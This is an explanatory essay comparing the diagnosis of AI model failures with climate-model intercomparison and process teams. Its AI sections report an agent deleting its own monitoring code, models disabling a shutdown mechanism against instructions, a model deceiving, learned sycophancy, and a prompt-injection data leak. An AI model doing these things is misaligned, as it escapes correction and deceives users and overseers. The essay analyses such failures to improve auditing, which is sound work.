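# How Institutions Jointly Audit and Diagnose Failures in Large AI Models

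## What does it mean to diagnose a fault in a learned system?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code. A large model has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set automatically during training. People who want to explain a failure therefore have to work from records and experiments, which are usually spread among the company that built the model, outside testing groups, universities and government institutes.

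Suppose a company finds that one of its AI agents (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) has deleted the code that monitored its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, uses this case to show why it matters what led the model to do this. The model may have been confused, for instance because it was trying to speed up a program and treated the monitoring code as a source of delay. In that case, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them would be enough. If the model deleted the code to escape oversight, it would also look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

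The same harmful action, such as a deletion, can be a mistake or a sign of misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a *mistake* as harm the system causes without knowing that its outputs will do so, and *misalignment* as harm it knowingly causes against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that training has made "instinctive", so misalignment does not require anything like a human plan. For mistakes, it recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release. For misalignment, it recommends better training and, in case that fails, security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

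Alarming behaviour can have a harmless cause. The Alignment Forum post collects ten such cases. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The models turned out to be confused about which instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made this clear by prioritising the shutdown instruction. The ten cases were selected to prove the point, so they don't show how common harmless causes are. They do show that a bad action is weak evidence of a bad motive, which is the starting point of what the post calls model forensics.

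### Symptoms, causes and contributing conditions

A *symptom* is bad behaviour that someone observes. A *cause* is what produced the symptom, which would have been absent or much weaker without it. A *contributing condition* makes a symptom more frequent or widespread but would not have produced it alone. A *diagnosis* is an explanation that names a symptom's cause and has survived a test that could have refuted it.

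OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a small and fairly complete example. The symptom was that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". This counted against one possible explanation, that the models were picking up a fashion from the internet, because the word should then have turned up fairly evenly across ChatGPT.

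OpenAI then looked at its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a program scores a model's outputs and strengthens whatever scores well. One score was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it favoured outputs with creature words over outputs to the same problem without them. OpenAI named this score as the cause. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI said a contributing condition was that developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, so a verbal tic rewarded in one round of training can return in the next. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins.

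The evidence that the reward was a cause is good, because a prediction based on the rival explanation failed and the comparison of scores could have contradicted the reward explanation. The role of the reused outputs is less certain, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data as parts of one repair, and it reports no training run that changed only one of the two.

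Most failures result from a chain of causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation to sort these causes into three groups. System factors are choices made in development. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and are the last step before the harm. In one of their examples, an agent sends a user's private information to a stranger after reading a web page that contains malicious instructions. The developer can screen inputs better, and whoever runs the agent can block such pages. An investigation that concluded only that the model misread the page would miss both fixes.

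### Measuring, auditing and diagnosing

Measuring a model, auditing it and diagnosing a failure are separate jobs, though one team may do all three. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) contains a typical measurement. The researchers gave each model 44 prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers against a written rubric. They also read a sample of the worst answers to check the grading. The resulting score can be used to compare models, but not to explain why they differ.

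Some things are also harder to measure than others. As UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out, a capability test asks what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model actually will misbehave. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

An *audit* is a structured examination of a model, its records or its developer's practices by people who can report faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit: evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. The paper uses "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, only for audits by outside examiners with deep access to non-public information.

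An audit may check whether a developer kept to its safety policy, and it can end without finding a failure to explain. Diagnosis starts from a symptom and ends with a tested cause. Audits also find symptoms to diagnose, and measuring a symptom can test a diagnosis, because the score should fall when someone removes the supposed cause.

### How a large model is made, and where faults enter

A large model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In the first stage, pre-training, a program runs large amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters until it predicts well what comes next. Along the way, developers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, which an investigator can later use to find out when a behaviour first appeared. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning then trains the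 model on scores instead of examples. For *deployment*, the developer puts the finished model in a product. A system prompt gives it standing instructions, and a *harness*, the software around the model, supplies its tasks and tools and records what it does.

A fault can enter at any of these stages, and Ezell and colleagues collect examples from most of them. Pre-training text may be false, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model forget things it had learned. In reinforcement learning, people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, which teaches the model to flatter. OpenAI had a failure of this sort in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination.

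Faults can also arise in deployment. In May 2025, xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Other faults arise in the harness, the software around the model. For example, a programming agent may leave a bug in place because the harness didn't pass on all the error messages. Someone who saw only the unfixed bug could easily blame the model's training.

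How hard a fault is to repair depends largely on the stage at which it entered. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but a fault in the reward may require new training, and by then it may have reached the next model. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company resorted to adding an instruction to its programming tool's prompt.

### Levels of access

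The access a developer grants limits what an examiner can establish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms for access from software testing. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and reading outputs, *grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and *white-box* access gives a full view of those workings, including the parameters. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model. For diagnosis, it is useful to distinguish five levels of access.

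| Level of access | What the examiner can use | A question that the level before it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to any input | Does the symptom return when an outsider repeats the request? (Published reports alone cannot settle this.) |
| Transcripts with reasoning | Full records of runs, with tool calls and the chain of thought, the text a model writes before or between its actions | Was the task beyond the model, or did the model hold back? |
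| Activations and parameters | The numbers inside the network, both stored and in use | Does a particular internal feature drive the behaviour, so that suppressing the feature stops it? |
| Training data and logs | Datasets, reward records, checkpoints, lists of changes | Which examples or rewards taught the model the behaviour? |
| Staff and documents | Interviews, internal reports, records of approvals | Why did the developer make the change, and did its staff carry out the checks they were supposed to? |

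*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access, the lowest level, should be the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the system itself, whereas a description of the system might be wrong. The levels are also less cumulative than the table suggests. White-box access typically does not include the training data, as the same paper notes, and an investigator might get logs without parameters.

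Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, value reasoning text because it helps to distinguish a refusal or an apparently weak performance from a real limit of ability. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that most affect its behaviour. *Why did my model do that?*, another Alignment Forum post, describes a test in which Kimi K2.5 often reported apparent wrongdoing it came across in emails about funding. The model endorsed many motives at once. When the researchers removed parts of the material in turn, removing the ethical content changed its behaviour most, although ethics was not the motive it had cited most often.

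Examiners also have limited time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the independent testing organisation Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week may be enough to find a symptom, but tracing it to a cause usually means designing new tests after the first results and repeating them on the same version of the model.

### Why several institutions take part

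The developer has to take part because it holds the records. OpenAI's work on the goblins drew on user traffic, reward scores and training examples, none of which an outsider could have seen. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a 2025 security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose confidential data. From the public notices, they could list plausible factors in the system, its context and its behaviour. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of its defences to establish which factors mattered. Public databases of AI incidents also lack this evidence because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

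Outsiders are more independent than a company's own safety staff, who, according to Brundage and colleagues, can face pressure to narrow a review or approve a model early so that a launch can go ahead. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* shows the value and limits of outside review. OpenAI had discovered that the automatic graders in some of its reinforcement learning could see the models' chains of thought, which might teach a model to leave revealing statements out of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated, concluded that serious damage was unlikely, and sent a draft of its findings to Redwood, an AI safety research organisation.

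The reviewer at first struggled to judge key claims because the draft lacked crucial facts. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, but withheld the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important missing fact. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, but said the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting.

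Another reason is that an audit may require expertise in computer security, biology or the inner workings of neural networks. Brundage and colleagues expect that a lead auditor will often have to bring in other firms. They also cite pre-release testing by British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then corrected.

Some questions also need models from more than one company. If a symptom appears in every developer's models, the cause probably lies in something they share; if it appears in only one developer's, the search can start with what that developer did differently. *Why did my model do that?* reports that DeepSeek R1 deceived in one case because it tended to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written into its record. They did not see this in the other models they studied. In a post on its Alignment Science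 Blog, Anthropic (2026) reports running the same simulations on models from six developers, including its own. Comparing behaviour requires only the models, but comparing causes would require each developer's training records, which competitors do not show to one another.

Charnock and colleagues list three drawbacks of cooperation for the developer: information may leak, supervision takes staff time, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. They think confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and other safeguards common elsewhere can probably contain these problems.

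Groups that work together rely on four methods. A *shared test suite* gives them a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so they can compare results from different models. With *stated hypotheses*, investigators write down the result they would expect from each possible cause before they run the test. *Model Incrimination* similarly draws hypotheses from a model's reasoning and then changes the environment to check them. A *small test case* reproduces the suspected fault in a model or task simple enough for many groups to run and examine in detail. A *shared archive* keeps the transcripts, settings and findings from past failures, so that another team can repeat the analysis or recognise the same fault in a different model.

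## How do climate modellers share the work of finding model errors?

The knowledge needed to explain a climate model's failure has long been spread across many places. Dozens of centres around the world build their own climate models, and the results often differ from one another and from measurements. Modellers work together in two main ways to find out why. In an *intercomparison project*, many groups run the same experiment on their own models and pool the output. In a *climate process team*, outside specialists work with the staff of a few modelling centres on one process that the models simulate poorly.

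### What a general circulation model is

A general circulation model is a computer program that simulates how air and ocean water move around the Earth and carry heat and moisture. It typically divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes. It uses equations from classical physics to calculate how much mass and energy pass from each box to its neighbours in each short time step.

Many important processes are too small for the grid to represent. In about a dozen of the atmospheric models run in the early 1990s, a grid box measured roughly 280 to 440 kilometres from north to south, so a single box could hold thousands of clouds. Modellers therefore use *parameterisations*, sub-models that estimate the combined effect of small processes on a whole box. A cloud parameterisation, for instance, may use a box's temperature and humidity to estimate how much cloud it contains. A full model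 contains dozens of parameterisations, grouped into larger modules for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice.

Unlike the parameters of a language model, the parts of a climate model have names and purposes, and people wrote them by hand. But the philosopher of science O'Loughlin explains in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that specialists from many fields write the sub-models, and that no member of a development team fully knows how all of them came about. Modellers also *tune* a model by adjusting uncertain numbers in it until the output fits observations better. Each centre tunes differently, and until fairly recently modellers seldom discussed these choices in public, though they can affect the model's errors.

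In the 1970s, climate modelling was a small enough field that a scientist could claim to know an entire model and compare it with a colleague's in conversation. Today, people learn how a model behaves largely by running it, changing it and running it again. This knowledge usually stays with the team that did the work, according to a history by Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues that O'Loughlin cites.

### The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project

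Early comparisons were informal and involved few models. At a conference in Washington in 1978, 81 scientists from ten countries presented their results, often comparing one large model with one or two simpler ones. Stephen Schneider, one of the scientists, proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which held that anyone who wants to understand cause and effect should change no more than one thing in a model at a time.

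In 1989, the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme called for a more systematic comparison of models. One of the programme's working groups then set up the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), according to the AMIP Newsletter's *AMIP II Guidelines* (1996). The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison, a group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran the project with money from the US Department of Energy.

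*AMIP* (Gates, 1992) describes a design in which every group simulated the same ten years, from January 1979 to December 1988. A longer period would have given more representative results, but global observations are scarcer for earlier years. The decade included the strong El Niño of 1982–83, a large warming of the tropical Pacific, which gave the models a major disturbance to reproduce.

Every group also used the same observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, which the organisers supplied for each of the 120 months. The models therefore did not have to simulate the ocean. When a model does simulate the ocean, an error in its atmosphere may come from an error in its ocean. Using what Gates calls a "perfect" ocean rules out that explanation. The organisers also fixed carbon dioxide in the air at 345 parts per million and the strength of sunlight at 1,365 watts per square metre.

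The organisers left some choices to the groups, partly to keep the rules simple. Each group chose its own starting weather, which the organisers expected to stop mattering after about a month. Each also used its own treatment of soil moisture, snow and vegetation, and its own map of mountain heights. This was a gap in the design, because a difference between two models over a continent could come from the soil as easily as from the clouds.

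Each group also had to supply the same list of results. The list included monthly averages of quantities such as air pressure at sea level, rainfall-related moisture, cloudiness, wind and temperature, some of them at three heights in the atmosphere. It also included the effect of clouds on radiation, which groups obtained by computing the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere with and without clouds. The organisers also asked for a record of the model's state every six hours, because later studies might need details that monthly averages lose.

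Livermore stored the results in one file format that worked on any machine and gave participants the software to read it. The laboratory also offered computer time to groups that wanted to run their simulation there. Its staff began a database describing how each model worked and gathered observations for the same decade to compare with the output. Nearly every group in the world that worked on such models took part, 31 in all.

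Summary statistics from all this would show how large each model's errors were, but Gates expected that explaining the errors would take closer study. The project therefore had *diagnostic subprojects*, each devoted to one process, phenomenon or region. Scientists submitted proposals, and a panel decided which to approve. The organisers then asked each modelling group whether it would release its data for the subproject and whether it wanted to join the analysis. Several of AMIP's 26 subprojects found causes of errors. One found a link between the models' treatment of clouds and errors in the amount of heat that the oceans would have to carry.

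### Rules for studying other people's models

Participants in the first round were unsure what they owed one another, so the panel wrote down the obligations for the second, AMIP II. According to the AMIP Newsletter, approved subprojects got the data first, and the data became public two years after a simulation entered the archive. In return, subproject leaders had to report their progress every year and tell the modelling groups how they were using the data. Before submitting a paper, they had to send it to every group whose results they had used and allow at least a month for comments. The panel could withdraw access from anyone who did not comply.

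Other rules protected modelling groups from unfair comparison. Authors could use a few models to illustrate a point, but they had to compare all the available ones somewhere in the paper. They also had to state each model's version and warn that one subproject's results might not reflect a model's overall performance. The warning was justified because attempts to rank the models in the first round had given very different orders depending on what the authors examined. Papers were to credit the modelling groups collectively, and individuals became co-authors only if they had contributed directly.

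The panel also extended the simulated period to the end of February 1996 and required groups to let slow-changing quantities such as deep soil moisture settle before that period began. Livermore recommended a common map of land and sea and checked the quality of every submission before accepting it as official. Groups with enough computing power could run at least six simulations that differed only in their starting conditions. Because weather is chaotic, these runs produced different results, and the differences showed how much of an apparent error might be due to chance.

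### From AMIP to CMIP

A model that needs observed sea temperatures cannot project future climate. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, therefore compares models that simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. In its first phase, 21 models ran a single experiment. It has since grown to over 100 models, hundreds of experiments and more than 15 petabytes of public output (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic benchmarking of climate models*). To enter the sixth phase, a modelling group had to complete a small set of core experiments and a simulation of the climate since industrialisation, which analysts could check against measurements.

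CMIP's seventh phase is now under way. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne, 2025) sets out its design. CMIP (2025) describes a mandatory core and an optional "Assessment Fast Track", a selection of experiments meant to produce results in time for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. CMIP's instructions to modellers still list the AMIP experiment in the core, so giving every model the same ocean conditions remains a standard way to examine the atmosphere separately after more than three decades.

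Modelling centres benefit from joining comparisons. The National Research Council's *A National Strategy for Advancing Climate Modeling* (2012) notes that in smaller comparisons of single processes, one leader usually prepares the case and analyses everyone's output. The other groups get a useful analysis of their models with little effort. CMIP also gives developers a deadline, without which they might go on changing a model indefinitely.

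CMIP itself takes far more resources, and its full set of experiments can use a substantial part of a centre's computing power for a year or longer. The committee also reported that deadlines sometimes forced decisions about a model before the science was ready, and that the pressure could burn out the people most involved. It still judged the smaller comparisons well worth the effort, but called them only one part of improving models, because parameterisations interact and a new cloud scheme that improves one model may not improve another.

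There are now so many models that analysts rely on shared software. *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* (Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes several open packages, including ESMValTool, the PCMDI Metrics Package (from the group that ran AMIP) and ILAMB, which focuses on land. A related project, Obs4MIPs, supplies observations in the same format as the models' output, so analysts do not each have to convert them.

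Such software often produces a chart of coloured squares, one for each combination of model and variable. To colour each one, the program takes the difference between the simulated and observed values at each place, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. It then scales this error by the median for all the models, so the colour shows whether the model's error is larger or smaller than typical. Modellers can use the chart to see quickly where to look, but two faults in a model can cancel out and leave a small error. Hassler and colleagues warn that a good score may hide problems in individual processes.

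The organisers of CMIP's sixth phase had hoped to run these packages automatically as soon as new output arrived. They could not fully do so because some centres' files departed from the format all the centres had agreed to, often in apparently trivial ways. For the seventh phase, a task team is building a new system for automatic checks, the Rapid Evaluation Framework.

### Why an "ensemble of opportunity" is hard to diagnose

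Climate scientists often call the collection of models in AMIP or CMIP an *ensemble of opportunity*. It contains the models that happened to exist and whose developers chose to take part. Nobody planned how the models would differ from one another.

This makes causes hard to isolate. Suppose two models disagree about how much the tiny particles in polluted air cool the climate. If they differed only in how they treat those particles, that would explain the disagreement. In practice they also differ in grid size, cloud schemes and which processes they include. O'Loughlin finds this in the climate panel's 2007 report, where models that treated particles differently also differed in many other respects. Comparing such models therefore breaks Schneider's one-change rule.

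A single centre can test the differences between versions of its model one at a time. In 1983, James Hansen's group at NASA compared an old version of its model with a new one by examining each change to the physics individually. More recently, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why it had become too warm, and traced most of the problem to clouds. Someone who has only the output of 31 models cannot do this. Even with access to the programs, it is unclear which of the many differences to vary first.

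O'Loughlin argues that these features of the comparisons, rather than the complexity of each model, may best explain why AMIP diagnosed fewer errors than its founders had hoped. Explaining why two models disagree takes someone who knows how the first was tuned and someone who knows the second. He also suspects that once the output came in a uniform format, some scientists found it easier to compute statistics for the whole collection than to look for causes. His explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. He acknowledges that the complexity of the models and the shortage of observations at the time could also be responsible.

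An ensemble of opportunity is better at showing which errors are common than at showing what causes them. Shortly before AMIP, a comparison of 14 atmospheric models found that all of them made the lower atmosphere too cold in the tropics. This suggests a shared cause, but the comparison cannot show which of the models' common features causes the error.

### Climate process teams

Climate process teams grew out of a complaint that expensive new observations took too long to improve models. Committees of US CLIVAR, an American research programme on climate variability, raised it around 2000. The people who measured clouds or ocean currents seldom worked with the people who wrote the models' code. The European weather centre, ECMWF, offered a partial example of such collaboration, because it often invited outside experts to work with its developers.

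US CLIVAR's *Climate Process Teams* defines a climate process team as a funded project across several institutions, focused on one process or a set of related ones. The team includes people who make observations, people who simulate the process in detail, theorists, and model developers from at least two modelling centres. They work out how sensitive the models are to uncertainties about the process and agree on measurements to compare with the models' output. They then write a better parameterisation, test it and add it to the models.

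Two federal agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the National Science Foundation, supported the first teams from 2003 and a second round from 2010. A team typically had 7 to 12 lead investigators and several postdoctoral researchers, according to *Translating process understanding to improve climate models* (Subramanian, Ummenhofer and colleagues, 2016).

Some of the postdoctoral researchers and other support staff worked inside the modelling centres as *liaisons*. A university scientist might have a promising idea for representing clouds but no practical way to try it in a program that only the centre's staff understood. The liaison could run the simulations and help write the idea into the code. The centres helped choose which processes deserved a team, so they had a reason to use the results.

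### What the teams achieved

In 2015, Christopher Bretherton, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, reviewed the teams' first decade in *Has a decade of Climate Process Teams strengthened U.S. climate model development?* He credits them with changes to models in regular use. One is a cloud scheme called CLUBB in the Community Atmosphere Model of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Another is a scheme for turbulent mixing in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, used in the forecasting models of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). Subramanian and colleagues also credit the teams with several improvements to ocean models, such as better mixing where dense water flows along the sea floor.

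Bretherton had helped to lead three teams himself, and each was smaller than the one before. (GFDL is the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton.)

| Years | Subject | Modelling centres | Outside lead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | How low-latitude clouds affect the warming a model predicts | NCAR, GFDL, NASA Goddard | 7 |
| 2010–2013 | The change from flat sheets of cloud to separate heaps over subtropical seas | NCEP, NCAR | 3 (and one co-investigator) |
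| 2014–2017 | Clouds and the lowest layer of the atmosphere | NCEP, GFDL | 2 |

Later teams also worked more narrowly, concentrating on putting one parameterisation into one model, because American funders expected success within two or three years. Bretherton says such a task is easier to finish in that time. An error that arises from the interaction of several processes would be hard to fix on this schedule, since nobody knows in advance which piece of code needs replacing.

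Most of the atmospheric teams worked on clouds. Modellers already blamed clouds and turbulence for many of their models' faults, so the centres repeatedly ranked them first. Cloud specialists had also already learned, through an international project in the 1990s, how to choose test cases with model developers and what to compare. Bretherton thought the narrow range of topics was the biggest problem with the atmospheric teams. He suggested that exchanges between land and air, ice inside clouds, and tuning would also have made good subjects.

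Bretherton conceded that less organised and less expensive efforts might have had a similar effect on the models. Ummenhofer, Subramanian and Legg were more confident. Their 2017 article in Eos reported a consensus that the teams had advanced climate models further than ordinary funding and smaller groups could have. Bretherton and Legg were both close to the programme, having led teams themselves, and neither judgment includes a comparison with similar processes that had no team. Cloud schemes improved greatly after 2000, but Bretherton notes that many other things contributed.

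The effect on people is easier to see. Bretherton names three liaisons who went on to careers in model development at GFDL and NCAR, and says the teams gave the modelling centres, especially NCEP, a stronger network of outside collaborators. When a liaison stays on after the grant ends, the centre keeps someone who knows both the process and the code.

Subramanian and colleagues based their 2016 white paper on surveys of modelling centres and research projects and on a workshop with 90 participants. They recommended that the teams continue, with several centres in each. They also found that representing a process better does not always make a model more accurate. The new scheme may interact with others in unexpected ways, rest on unrepresentative observations, or take too much computing time. Some errors, including a false second band of heavy tropical rain over the Pacific, had lasted through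 many generations of models. They therefore proposed that some new teams start from a known error or from the links between ocean and air, rather than from a single process.

It also pointed out that modelling centres do not have enough staff to work closely with large numbers of university scientists, and that the agencies that fund the centres have different priorities. Some of the most useful analysis comes near the end of a project or after its funding has stopped, when scientists can finally see how a new parameterisation affects the whole simulated climate.

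US CLIVAR's *Program Brief on Climate Process Teams* (2025) draws on the views of the leaders of four more recent teams. They valued exchanging unpublished findings between centres, including evidence that a certain way of writing a parameterisation was unstable or unlikely to help. Journals publish few such failures, so without these exchanges another centre might spend months repeating one. The review panel saw no need to redesign the scheme, though its own programme had created it.

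It suggested that applicants be free to argue for a process instead of choosing from a list, and that the calls expressly include processes at the boundaries between parts of a model. It also suggested that teams release their diagnostic software openly and meet other teams regularly. Teams may also need money for software engineers, because few researchers both understand the theory of the process and can work on the inner code of a climate model.

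### What an AI version would lack

The two designs suit different stages of an investigation. An intercomparison project can cover almost every model in a field and show which errors are common, without requiring anyone to hand over a model's code. A process team studies only a few models and one process, but its members can change the code and rerun the model, so they can test a suspected cause and fix it. The National Research Council describes cases where process teams had dedicated funding to use the results of comparisons to improve models.

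AI researchers could copy much of AMIP's procedure. A shared evaluation harness would be the nearest equivalent of AMIP's prescribed ocean conditions. Groups could also agree on what to record, how to format it and how long a developer has to comment before publication.

Institutions auditing language models would have an equivalent of climate observations only for some tasks, such as arithmetic or code that must pass a test. Climate modelling centres all agree that their models should reproduce the real climate, and a satellite's measurements of sunlight reflected by clouds don't depend on what any centre expects. These records still have gaps and measurement errors, and Beadling and colleagues warn that a model and a dataset sometimes use the same name for different quantities. But no measurement shows how a language model ought to handle an ambiguous order, so if two models handle one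 differently, the comparison alone cannot show which is at fault.

AI companies would find it harder to reproduce the openness between rival climate centres. The centres compete mostly for scientific standing, and in the United States a few public agencies pay for much of the work. The centres let Livermore document their models, let liaisons into their offices and told one another which ideas had failed. AI companies sell competing products and guard the details of their training, and OpenAI guarded them even from its reviewer at Redwood.

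A process team also needs a part of the model to work on. Climate developers can replace one cloud scheme with another, although the effects may spread through the model. A language model, by contrast, has no separate component for honesty or for following instructions. An AI process team would have to work on something that developers can change, such as a reward or a set of training examples, and would need the developer to repeat part of the training to test each change.

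## Can an error be traced to one part of a complex model?

A climate process team that writes a new cloud scheme believes the old one causes errors. Philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can know this when a model has dozens of interacting parts. The same doubt applies to neural networks, where it is less clear what the parts are.

### The argument that only the whole model can be judged

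Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that climate scientists lack what they call *analytic understanding* of their models, which requires being able to say how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. In their abstract, they call this "either extremely difficult or even impossible".

Errors in a climate model are hard to trace to one part, partly because the parts interact while the model runs. One sub-model may compute how warm air rises, another may use the result to estimate cloud cover, and a third may use the clouds to compute how radiation heats the air, which then changes how the air rises. If the simulated clouds are wrong, the mistake may have started in any of the three. Lenhard and Winsberg call this *fuzzy modularity*, meaning that the model has separate modules but nobody can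 judge them separately.

Developers also use *kludges*, clumsy fixes that work without anyone fully understanding why. A developer adopts a kludge because it improves the current version of the whole model on current measures. The kludge may hide an error in another part of the model, and correcting that error later can make the output worse.

Finally, early choices limit later ones. Developers build and test each new sub-model alongside those already in the program, so later parts depend on earlier ones, including the kludges. Lenhard and Winsberg call this *generative entrenchment*, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

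They conclude that climate models face *confirmation holism*, meaning that a comparison with observations tests the whole model at once, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not where. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that complex simulations cannot entirely avoid techniques that blur the boundaries between modules. *Better calibration of cloud parameterizations and subgrid effects increases the fidelity*, a paper by modellers on an American climate model, notes that errors spread from one process to another and can offset each other, which makes a model harder to interpret and improve.

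As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg cite the intercomparison projects. The founders of AMIP had hoped to link the models' strengths and weaknesses to specific parts of the models, but a review of the project in the late 1990s reported that many errors remained unexplained. By the third phase of its successor, CMIP, this goal had almost disappeared from the proposals. Even in the Aqua-Planet Experiment, which compared models under simplified conditions, researchers put off explaining why the models differed.

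### O'Loughlin's reply

O'Loughlin objects that Lenhard and Winsberg make a claim about individual models, but their examples all come from comparisons of many models. Such a comparison could fail to explain an error even if every team understood its own model perfectly, because the models differ in many ways and the details are spread across many teams. AMIP's unexplained errors are compatible with both accounts.

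He also finds the standard of analytic understanding unclear. If scientists show that a cloud scheme causes an error, a sceptic can still ask whether it causes all of the error or only half, since the scheme interacts with the rest of the model. If this objection always succeeds, no evidence could establish a diagnosis, and Lenhard and Winsberg would have had no reason to examine the record of the intercomparison projects. Yet they did examine it, and they accept that it contains some successful diagnoses.

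Developers are also less bound by early choices than the argument suggests, because they sometimes rewrite large parts of a model's code. In 2025, Eos reported on Proske and Melsen's interviews with 11 scientists and programmers who work on the German climate model ICON. Many of them treat a suspected bug as a scientific problem, predicting how it would affect the model's behavior and then testing the prediction. But they usually stop testing code once it is in the model, unless the model behaves strangely, and they may leave a suspected bug alone if they think its effect is small. Other parts of the model could then come to depend on the bug.

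O'Loughlin's reply weakens Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence but does not show that individual models are easy to diagnose. To argue that they are, he cites cases in which scientists named the source of an error.

### Errors that climate scientists have traced

Gleckler and colleagues (1995) carried out one of AMIP's diagnostic subprojects. AMIP gave every model the same sea temperatures, so the models did not simulate ocean currents, but they did compute how much heat entered and left the sea surface. Gleckler's team could work out from this how much heat the currents would have to carry. If a region of the sea takes in more heat than it gives off but does not warm up, currents must be carrying the surplus elsewhere.

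The ocean as a whole carries heat from the tropics towards the poles. In some of the 15 models, however, the implied transport over much of the Southern Hemisphere ran north, towards the equator. The team suspected clouds, because earlier comparisons had shown that models differed widely in how their clouds affected the Earth's radiation. When they repeated the calculation with observed cloud effects in place of the simulated ones, the implied transport ran south, towards the pole.

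In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) regard this as a diagnosis of a component, because the error went away when the team replaced the suspected part's output. The test could have failed, so it is good evidence that wrong cloud effects led to the wrong transport. But the team replaced data and did not change any model's code, so the test cannot show whether a model's clouds were wrong because its cloud scheme was poor or because its winds and humidity were wrong. The team also did not examine each model's clouds individually.

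Another AMIP subproject shows that the obvious explanation for an error can be wrong. Sengupta and Boyle (1997) compared four models that had all started from the same code. Three of them shared a sub-model for convection, the rising of humid air that forms tall clouds, yet these three did not make similar errors. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation seemed to matter more.

Pitari and colleagues (2014) compared only four models and described each in detail. The models simulated a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny sulphate particles. Three of the models included chemical reactions on the surface of these particles, and one left them out. The reactions reduce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone, and so limit ozone loss above roughly 20 kilometres. The model without the reactions lacked this effect. Ozone warms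 the air by absorbing sunlight, and polar air at those heights cooled more in this model than in the others.

This explanation traces the symptom, step by step, to one part of the model. The scientists could work it out because they had few models to compare and knew how each one worked. But the four models also differed in other ways, such as how they represented particle sizes. Adding the missing reactions to the fourth model and running it again would test the explanation directly.

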